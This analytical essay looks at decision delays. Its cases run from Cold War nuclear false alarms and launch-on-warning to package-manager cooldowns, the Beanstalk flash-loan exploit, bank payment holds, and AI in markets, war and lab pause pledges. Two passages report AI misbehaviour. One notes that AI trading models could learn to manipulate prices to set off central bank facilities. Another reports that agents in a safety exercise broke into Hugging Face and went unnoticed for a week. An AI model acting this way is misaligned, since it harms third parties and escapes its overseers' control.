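By the 1970s, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The system that watched for launches from submarines gave three to seven minutes. The president had less time than that to decide, because officers first had to check the warning and reach him, and his order then had to reach the missile crews. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. Soviet leaders had less warning. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that Soviet radars gave them up to 15 minutes, which the Soviet Union hoped to double with new satellites.

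Under the timing condition, a nuclear first strike wins if it destroys the other side's weapons, or kills the people who can order their use, before the response takes effect. The defender can try to decide how to respond within a few minutes, or decide beforehand. It can also keep some weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, so that the attacker can't finish disarming it and the response can come late.

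### Launching on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles when satellites and radars indicate an attack, before anything has exploded. It saves missiles in fixed silos from destruction, but leaders have to rely entirely on the warning system, and they can't call the missiles back.

The Soviet Union considered launching its missiles on warning of an attack in the late 1960s and rejected the idea. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives two main reasons. Soviet radars couldn't detect missiles early enough, and American missiles weren't yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet ones in their silos. Soviet planners decided instead to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In the early 1980s they began preparing to fire during an attack, but still intended to wait for the first explosions.

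In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to launch. This procedure let the leaders respond to a doubtful warning within minutes without doing anything irreversible.

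American planners moved closer to launch on warning in the late 1970s, when an option to launch under attack became part of their war plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thinks this weakened the earlier safeguards, which had required confirmation that an attack was happening.

Russia's published doctrine now allows launch on warning. The 2020 version permits nuclear use if Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be partly meant to make attackers less sure what Russia would do. He expects that Russia's basic procedure has stayed much the same, because the Soviet Union's reasons for waiting still apply.

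### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Launch on warning is only as safe as the warnings, and several were false.

| Date | What the warning showed | Cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | One missile about to land off Oregon | A radar tracked part of an old rocket falling from orbit | No second radar confirmed it |
| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Test data on the live display | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
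| June 3, 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A faulty chip | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| June 6, 1980 | 2,000 missiles | The same fault | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| September 26, 1983 | Five missiles fired at the Soviet Union | Probably sunlight on high clouds | Too few missiles for a real attack |

Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, was on the conference call about the October warning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo he wrote that day, he called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules required the duty officer to bring in the defense secretary and the national security adviser, but he hesitated because only one radar had detected the missile. Then the missile's expected landing time passed.

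According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), officers noticed problems with the November warning within 60 seconds and declared it false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Brown said that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and according to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown was defending his own department's system, so his version may be too reassuring.

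The false alarm of June 3, 1980, began at about 2:26 a.m. on a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers. Within two minutes the command's duty controller had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Later a display at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens stayed clear, and its staff had no way to see what it was sending.

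In Gates's account, a call from Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Odom told him that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The June date fits better because the numbers and the hour are close to those in the official record of that night.

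The officers on duty in June doubted the warning within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers made no sense, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pentagon took 32 minutes to end its conference call, about as long as real missiles would have taken to arrive. The duty officer had raised the call to a higher level to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, and this led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

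Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be faulty. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting a bomber's engines when nobody is attacking is premature but easy to undo.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) expresses less trust in the people involved, who kept following their checklists even though they could see the sensors showed nothing. Strategic Air Command sent its crews out again on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

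In 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet center that checked satellite warnings. When the satellites reported five missiles, he reasoned that nobody starts a war with so few and reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. His reasoning might have failed against a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership.

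Chatham House says the false alarm Petrov handled could have led to a preliminary command, a more limited danger than the nuclear war people often credit him with preventing. By Podvig's account of the procedure, Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions after that command, and there wouldn't have been any.

### Deciding before the attack

In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach the president in time. This meant that killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation. But it also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake, and each of them might know less about the situation than the president would.

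The Soviet Union dealt with the same problem through Perimeter, a system of rockets that could fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos. Podvig describes a reserve command post that could give the order only after the leadership had sent the preliminary command, nuclear weapons had exploded, and the post had established that the leaders and the main command center were gone.

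Perimeter is often called the "Dead Hand" because of claims that it could launch without human involvement. The National Security Archive describes a few military personnel in a deep bunker who would launch the rockets. How much freedom they had to refuse is unknown. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode, which the government would switch on in a crisis after warning the adversary. The idea didn't win enough support, and according to Podvig the system never operated that way.

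In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a fully automatic form of retaliation. His *doomsday machine* was a computer that would destroy all human life if, for example, it detected five nuclear explosions over the United States. Killing a president or cutting a telephone line would not stop it. Kahn used the machine to show why a deterrent should not be judged only by how frightening and certain it is. He thought it unacceptable because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

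### How a small yearly risk accumulates

An automatic system could also respond to an attack that wasn't happening. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since an American radar network started up in 1960, or about 0.39 a year. NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them.

As an illustration, suppose that a machine had replaced the commander and that its rules would have rejected 99 percent of such alarms. The chance that it fires by mistake in a given year is then about 0.39 × 0.01, or 0.39 percent. If $p$ is the yearly chance, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in $n$ years is

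$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| False alarms the machine acts on | Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.9% | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.39% | 3.8% | 18% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.039% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

A machine that is right 99 times out of 100 still has an 18 percent chance of starting a nuclear war within 50 years. If two rival countries each had one, and the machines failed independently, the chance would be 32 percent.

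These figures assume that false alarms continue at the same rate. But three false alarms led to high-level conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about two a year. At that rate the 18 percent becomes 64 percent, though Brzezinski may have been counting a different kind of event.

Nobody knows which row of the table a real machine would belong in. A machine that required satellite and radar data to agree would have rejected all the American false alarms described here. But engineers can only write rules for failures they have thought of, and those rules can fail too. After the error of June 3, 1980, NORAD installed a program to catch any repeat, but it missed the one on June 6, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

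An automatic system that retaliates only after detecting nuclear explosions should make fewer mistakes than one that relies on radar. But a single explosion could be an accident, and Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one. The system would retaliate unless its designers had programmed it not to respond to a single explosion.

### Threats that leave something to chance

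Retaliating won't bring back a country's destroyed cities, so an attacker may doubt that the survivors would do it. Schelling answered that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. A country can make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by creating a risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control, as with the Berlin garrison.

Suppose an attacker would gain 20 units from a first strike and lose 1,000 if the defender retaliated. If it keeps the gain either way, it should expect a net loss from attacking once the chance of retaliation is above 2 percent. A defender can therefore deter the attack without a doomsday machine that guarantees retaliation, as long as the attacker believes the chance is above that threshold.

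The risk has to depend on what the adversary does. The danger that a faulty chip will set off an automatic system exists whether or not anyone attacks, so the adversary can't reduce it by behaving well. It may even give the adversary a reason to strike first and try to destroy the system.

The adversary also has to know about the threat, because a commitment it doesn't know about can't affect its choice. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine a few days before it plans to reveal it, and an American bomber sets the machine off before the announcement. Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for decades, and Perimeter became public in the West only after the Cold War, so neither could deter anyone who hadn't guessed that something like it existed.

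Even though Perimeter was secret, a Soviet leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because he knew that retaliation could follow even if he was killed. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its emphasis on delayed retaliation to the United States, and Podvig doubts that the United States would have believed the explanation. The Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable skepticism.

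### Submarines and the letters of last resort

A submarine hidden at sea doesn't need to fire within 30 minutes, because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. It can retaliate hours or days later, when nobody needs radar to know that an attack took place. Weapons on land can offer some of the same protection. According to the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

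Submarines give their owner more time to decide whether to retaliate, but they can shorten the other side's decision time. A submarine close to an enemy's coast can hit command posts within minutes, which makes launch on warning more tempting for that enemy.

The crew also needs to know what to do if nobody is left to give orders. By custom, British prime ministers write a *letter of last resort* to the commander of each missile submarine soon after taking office. The commander would open it only after establishing that an attack had destroyed the British government. The letter might tell him to retaliate, hold fire, place himself under an ally's command or use his own judgment. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

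The letters' existence is public but their contents are secret, so an attacker can't rule out retaliation even if the prime minister has privately decided against it. In Schelling's sense, the threat leaves something to chance. But the prime minister has to write the letters without knowing who will attack or why. If a missile strikes Britain because of another country's faulty chip, an order to retaliate could start a war over an accident.

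### Retaliation that allows for mistakes

Removing people from the response makes retaliation harder for an attacker to prevent, but those people might have noticed a false alarm. The arrangements differ in how much they risk failing to retaliate or retaliating by mistake.

| Arrangement | How an attacker might prevent retaliation | When people can still correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | By striking before leaders can decide | For a few minutes, before launch |
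| Authority given to commanders | By killing or cutting off all of them | Until a commander gives the order |
| Perimeter with a crew | By destroying the post or its rockets | While the crew checks the conditions |
| Doomsday machine | By disabling the machine itself | Only before someone switches it on |
| Hidden submarines | By finding and sinking them all | For hours or days |

A country can reduce the conflict between these aims by limiting its fast actions to ones it can reverse. Bomber crews that have started their engines can shut them down, and a preliminary command doesn't fire anything. But reversible steps can still look threatening to the other side. In 1980, American journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, and a defense official couldn't promise that they wouldn't.

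An attacker can also exploit a defender's willingness to check. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers who were good at spotting stray data might be slow to recognize a real attack that came just after it. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. This is a serious problem for a country whose missiles will be destroyed if it waits, but a country with submarines at sea can dismiss a real warning by mistake and still retaliate after the attacker's missiles land.

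## Waiting periods in software, cryptocurrency and bank payments

Hidden submarines give a government time to find out whether an attack is real. Software tools, cryptocurrency systems and banks, which all already face automated attackers, gain time by delaying an action before it takes effect. The delay works only if somebody inspects the action in the meantime and can still cancel it. As in Schwartau's rule for computer security, the delay must last longer than detection and response combined.

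### New releases of software packages

Most programs include *packages*, pieces of code that other people published on a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A *package manager* downloads them, and update tools such as GitHub's Dependabot propose new versions as they appear. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version under a trusted name, and these tools will spread it.

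GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack of this kind on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had over 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions redirected cryptocurrency payments and stayed online for about two hours.

PyPI (2026) gives a fuller timeline for LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models. The first report of malware arrived 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package, for a total of about two and a half hours. Users normally installed LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 40 to 50 percent of those installs fetched the newest version, which implies more than 100,000 malicious installs before the quarantine.

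With a waiting period, often called a *cooldown*, the package manager ignores any version published too recently. Suppose version 4.1 is 20 days old and version 4.2 came out yesterday. A project with a seven-day wait installs 4.1. If 4.2 turns out to be malicious and the registry removes it today, the project never installs it. The wait delays installation without delaying the registry's removal of a malicious version.

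William Woodruff argued for these waits in a November 2025 post, which Willison (2025) recommended the same day in *21st November 2025*. In eight of the ten past attacks Woodruff looked at, the attacker's window was shorter than a week, so a seven-day wait would have protected most users. A fourteen-day wait would have covered nine. The exception was presumably the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool. The attacker spent years winning the maintainer's trust, and the backdoor took five weeks to discover.

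Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait 40. All 40 were gone within two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have done just as well. (The last one has no known removal time.)

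The two lists have at least four attacks in common, so they don't confirm each other as much as they seem to. They also leave out malicious releases that nobody has noticed yet, which makes short waits look better than they are.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) counts five JavaScript package managers that added a waiting period within six months, starting with pnpm in September 2025. By September 2026, tools for Ruby, Elixir and other languages had added one too. Waiting periods appeared in more tools than any other new feature in the feeds Nesbitt follows for *Package manager trends* (2026).

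But few projects turned it on when they had to do so themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 of them, or 9 percent, had adopted its wait by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub released it. Most chose seven days. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checking tool.

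The default setting therefore matters a great deal, and defaults vary widely:

| Tool | Default wait |
|---|---|
| VS Code, for automatic updates to extensions | 2 hours |
| pnpm, since April 2026 | 1 day |
| Dependabot, since August 2026 | 3 days |
| Snyk, for automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days |
| npm | None |

A two-hour wait would have ended half an hour before PyPI quarantined LiteLLM. By default, pnpm also installs a version that hasn't completed the wait if a project accepts nothing older. npm has offered a waiting-period setting since February 2026, but Robert, who checked the release dates in npm's registry, argues that most projects effectively don't have it because it is off by default.

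### If everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, nobody would get hacked during that week, and the malicious version might reach them all at once when the week ended. In *On dependency cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) similarly objects that the ten attacks in Woodruff's tally took place when most targets updated quickly, so they can't show what attackers would do if most targets waited.

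The usual answer is that security companies scan new releases as soon as they appear, without waiting for a victim. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, and published versions that also installed a second, malicious package. Socket, which sells a scanner, says it flagged the second package six and a half minutes after publication. If scanners can work that fast, even a one-day wait leaves them plenty of time.

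This answers only part of the objection. Socket is reporting its own success, and PyPI credits 13 reports from users with speeding up its response to the LiteLLM attack. The XZ backdoor was found because a computer was running more slowly than expected, which a scanner reading the code might not have detected. If nobody installed new releases for a week, scanners would still find the attacks they can recognize, but some others would take longer to discover. Attackers could also write malware that stays dormant until the wait is over, and GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors.

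Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release before distributing it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. A registry-wide wait would protect a developer who installs one package outside her project's settings, where a cooldown may not apply. It would also let the registry notify maintainers before a release goes out. A maintainer who knew she hadn't published anything that day could then stop the release without understanding the malware.

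### Late security fixes

A waiting period also delays fixes. Suppose a maintainer publishes a fix for a security hole on Monday, and attackers start exploiting the hole on Wednesday. A project that waits seven days to install new releases is exposed for five days, until the following Monday.

Dependabot, Renovate and Hex can automatically lift the wait when somebody publishes a security advisory about the version a project is using. Other tools, such as Ruby's Bundler, let developers override the wait by hand. The automatic exception doesn't cover security fixes without an advisory or fixes for ordinary bugs, so these still arrive a week late.

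The exception also gives attackers a way around the wait. As insanitybit points out, an attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then report a vulnerability in the previous one. Update tools would then move users to the malicious version without waiting. Whoever publishes the advisory could catch this, but only by checking the new version as well as the reported vulnerability in the old one.

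### The Beanstalk theft

Many cryptocurrency systems run on programs that move money automatically, in transactions that usually can't be reversed. People with a stake in a system can often vote to change its program. A *time lock* delays a change so that users can read it before it takes effect and, if it looks dangerous, cancel it or withdraw their money.

Beanstalk, which issued a coin meant to hold a steady value, had a waiting period of this kind. It still lost about $77 million of users' assets on April 17, 2022, according to *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by its developers, Beanstalk Farms. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. The larger loss figure presumably includes the value of Beanstalk's own coins.

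Users got votes by depositing money. An emergency change needed two-thirds of the votes and couldn't take effect until 24 hours after it was proposed. The attacker made a small deposit, proposed a change that would hand over the system's assets, and waited 24 hours.

After that he used a *flash loan*, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails, so the lender doesn't ask for security. The attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, deposited it and received votes in return. To reach two-thirds, a newcomer needs twice as many votes as everyone else combined:

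$$\frac{x}{x + E} \ge \frac{2}{3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \ge 2E$$

where $x$ is the newcomer's votes and $E$ is everyone else's. The security firm Halborn reports that the attacker controlled 79 percent, or nearly four times as many as all the others together. He approved the change, took the assets and repaid the loan, all in the same transaction.

Anybody could read the proposal during the 24-hour wait, but its author had nowhere near enough votes to pass it. The votes that made it dangerous appeared only in the final transaction, after the wait had ended, so the wait gave defenders no time to respond to them.

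Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* blames Beanstalk for counting votes at the moment of execution instead of at a fixed earlier point. If Beanstalk had counted only votes that people held when the proposal appeared, the loan would have been useless. With a day's wait between the vote and the change, the attacker might still have borrowed enough votes to win, but users would have had time to see that a hostile change had passed. They would also have needed some way to cancel it or withdraw their money.

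A security auditor had reviewed Beanstalk's code but said it finished before the flaw was introduced, according to The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*. The 24-hour wait also came too early to catch the problem.

Software cooldowns can also start too early. For GitHub Actions, which developers use to build and test software automatically, Dependabot measures a version's age from the date of its code, not from its release. In Nesbitt's example, a version released yesterday has code dated 100 days ago, so it passes a seven-day wait immediately, though the public has had only a day to examine it.

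### Holds on suspicious bank payments

Some criminals trick people into sending them money, for example by pretending to be a builder who is owed for a job. The British call this *authorised push payment fraud*. The instruction does come from the bank's customer, so checking who sent it doesn't reveal the fraud.

British banks have to complete payments within set times, which used to leave them little chance to investigate suspected fraud. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) describes new rules that give them more time. If a bank has reasonable grounds by the end of the next business day to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, it may hold the payment for up to three more business days. A payment ordered on Monday might therefore be held until Friday. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay and may hold the payment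 only for as long as it needs to decide whether to send it.

This wait is much more selective than the others because it delays only payments that arouse suspicion. That spares most honest customers, but the hold can't catch a fraud that looks ordinary. The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, points out that banks don't have to use the power at all.

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* says the extra time is for contacting the customer or other relevant people. The customer can cancel the payment but may not recognize the fraud. A software maintainer knows immediately if she didn't publish a release, but a fraud victim ordered the payment and may still believe the criminal's story. The bank therefore has to find out something the victim doesn't know, perhaps from the bank that holds the receiving account.

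A fall in fraud after the rules took effect on October 30, 2024, wouldn't be enough to show that the holds work, because a separate requirement that banks reimburse victims of this type of fraud had begun 23 days earlier. That requirement gives banks a good reason to prevent fraud by any available means, including refusing more payments outright. A better test would count how many held payments were fraudulent, how many the bank or customer stopped, and how many honest ones arrived late. The FCA consulted on what information to collect from banks and how to evaluate their use of the delays, according to The Payments Association.

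### Many attacks at once

Like the one-second delay on the dialing machine, these waits do little about throughput.

Suppose a bank's staff can investigate 1,000 suspicious payments a day, but 1,500 arrive. The backlog grows by 500 a day, and after eight working days it reaches 4,000, or four days' work. New payments then start reaching the legal limit before anyone has looked at them, and the bank has to send or refuse about 500 a day without a proper check. With a longer limit, the same thing would happen later.

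Software registries rely more on automated inspection because they have to handle larger numbers. GitHub added more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages to its database in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. But an attacker can test malware against the scanners she has access to before publishing it, so a longer wait won't help those scanners detect it.

Waiting periods do reduce throughput when each attack depends on the one before. Some malicious packages are worms, which steal the credentials of developers who install them and use those credentials to publish more malicious packages. Without a waiting period, a worm can repeat this cycle many times in a day. If every developer waited a day before installing a new release, each cycle would take at least a day, and the registry could remove the first packages before the second cycle began.

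## Halts and triggers proposed for AI in markets, war and development

Officials worried about AI in markets have started from the trading halts that exchanges already have. In war, there is no central body like an exchange that could halt every army. In AI development, the companies that promise to stop also decide whether to keep that promise.

### Faster financial crises

In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators to calibrate trading halts for sudden price moves driven by AI. It also advised them to review margins, the deposits traders keep against losses, and to watch large traders outside the banking system more closely. It thought existing rules already dealt adequately with many of the risks.

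It isn't obvious whether a halt's threshold should be raised or lowered. A lower threshold would stop a fast fall sooner, but it might set off the magnet effect more often.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) doubt that trading halts would work against AI traders that anticipate them. In their model, AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because AI systems rely on much the same data and each has more reason to sell when the others are selling. A crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. They therefore want central banks to commit in advance to supplying cash through facilities that start automatically.

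Suppose several investment funds hold the same bonds, which will pay $100 each if nobody panics. A fund that sells immediately gets $95. If it waits and the others sell, it gets only $70. If $q$ is the chance that the others will sell, waiting is worth on average

$$100 - 30q$$

which is less than $95 once $q$ is above one in six. A fund can therefore have good reason to sell sound bonds, and AI traders working from the same data might all reach that conclusion within seconds.

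Suppose the central bank has promised to buy the bonds at $96 whenever the price falls that far. A fund that waits gets at least $96, so selling at $95 no longer makes sense, however nervous other funds are. The central bank may never have to buy any bonds. A promise to hold a meeting tomorrow wouldn't have this effect on traders who act within minutes.

But if the bonds turn out to be worth $60, the central bank has paid $96 for them and the funds have escaped most of their losses. Funds that expect this will buy riskier bonds. A central banker who takes a day to decide can check whether prices are falling because of panic or bad news, which an automatic facility mostly can't do. Overpaying for bonds would still be easier to survive than an automatic nuclear launch, since the central bank would lose only money.

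Traders might also set off the facility on purpose. The Bank of England said in an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system that AI models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model might push prices down to the level at which the central bank starts buying.

Switching off AI systems would be harder than suspending trading. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that financial firms may depend on AI to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. A bank that uses AI to manage its cash, for example, might start missing payments. A trading halt avoids this problem because it stops only the trades.

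### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. He fears a *flash war*, in which each side's machines respond to the other's too quickly for people to intervene. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers used in markets. He told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that there was still no good way to call a timeout in a war.

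Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a war might start by accident. Two rivals in a crisis have swarms of drones close to each other. Either swarm might be destroyed if the other struck first, so its software has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other swarm fires back. Neither side could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because it would have needed its rival's drones and software.

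In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' simple pricing programs reacted to each other and pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Suppose one program always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other 27 percent more. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they raise the price by about 26 percent a round, and a $100 book passes $23 million after 54 rounds. At one round a day, that takes almost eight weeks, which gives somebody time to notice, as one of the real sellers eventually did, but at ten rounds a second it would take less than six seconds.

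Officers who dealt with false nuclear alarms during the Cold War had at least a few minutes to check other sensors, but the swarms Altmann and Sauer describe would have no time for such checks.

In a war game that RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also chose how much autonomy to give their systems to show resolve. This is a form of pre-commitment, and it suggests that governments might hand decisions to machines in a crisis precisely because doing so is dangerous. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. One exploratory game can't show how likely any of this is.

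There are also good reasons to doubt that a whole war could start this way. A missile takes minutes to arrive and an army takes days, however quickly a computer gives the order. Flash wars are most plausible between forces that are already close together, or in computer networks. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous use of AI to be in those networks, according to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed him. He thinks a large-scale ground war fought at machine speed is probably several decades away.

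In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that militaries like to control their weapons and that leaders want to choose for themselves whether to escalate. AI might give them more time to think by detecting a missile launch sooner. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to say which side is right. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, while people trust a new system more than they should. During that period, an officer in Petrov's position might believe a computer's false alarm.

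Horowitz also thinks countries that are confident their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike have less reason to take risks with AI. A country that fears its weapons would not survive, as North Korea might, will find automation more tempting.

### Stopping a war with no exchange in the middle

As Altmann and Sauer note, no authority can halt rival states the way an exchange halts its traders.

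The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a proposal for automatic limits on a military's own AI, which would take effect once a conflict passed a preset level of intensity. A country could adopt these limits without its rival's agreement, but they would then restrain only that country. Suppose a country's drones stop attacking after it loses 50 of them in an hour. An enemy who knows this can destroy 50 within an hour and then advance while the rest hold back.

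The limits would be safer if they applied only to attacks. A ship's defenses could still shoot down incoming missiles on their own, since they may have only seconds to do it, but would need a person's permission to strike the launch site. The Soviet nuclear procedure similarly separated quick steps that leaders could reverse from a slow one that they couldn't. The line between defense and attack isn't always clear, though, because some defensive systems already aim automatically at the source of incoming fire.

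Competition could also weaken a country's restraint. In March 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than humans could react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

Altmann and Sauer want a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They admit that compliance would be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical and may differ only in a single software setting. A country could pass an inspection and change the setting back within minutes. They suggest that weapons carry tamper-resistant recorders, so that investigators could check afterward whether a person had chosen the target. The recorders might discourage cheating, but they couldn't stop a flash war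 in progress.

Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic and prefers narrower measures, including circuit breakers. He finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how to make one work.

Altmann and Sauer also consider an agreement among the leading powers to restrict encounters between swarms, though they doubt that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of capability. A minimum distance between swarms would be easier to check than limits on their software. If drones that fly at 100 kilometers an hour had to stay 50 kilometers apart, each side would have half an hour's warning, about as much as an intercontinental missile gives. A distance rule wouldn't help with faster weapons or attacks on computers.

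### American and Chinese agreements

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 nuclear policy review, to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. The agreement with China was a statement of principle with no inspections, and it didn't cover conventional drones or cyberattacks, where a flash war seems more likely to begin.

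After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement didn't specify a starting date, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

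VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

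The channel could help a government find out sooner what is happening and make it less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't halt anything. It would be useful in a crisis that lasts for hours, but not once two swarms have already fired. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Horowitz would add an agreement on sharing information about autonomous military systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

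A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's report, the company found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

### Promises to stop development

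AI developers have also set thresholds for halting their own work. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of danger and the precautions each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its precautions fell short of those requirements.

A new version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

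The case for the change is that stopping alone may achieve little. If a careful company is two months ahead and pauses for three, a less careful one will build the dangerous model first, and the pause will have delayed it by two months at most. Admitting this is also more honest than leaving in place a pledge the company no longer means to keep. The case against the change is that a company with a large lead can pause without being overtaken, so the pledge mattered most in a close race, where it no longer applies.

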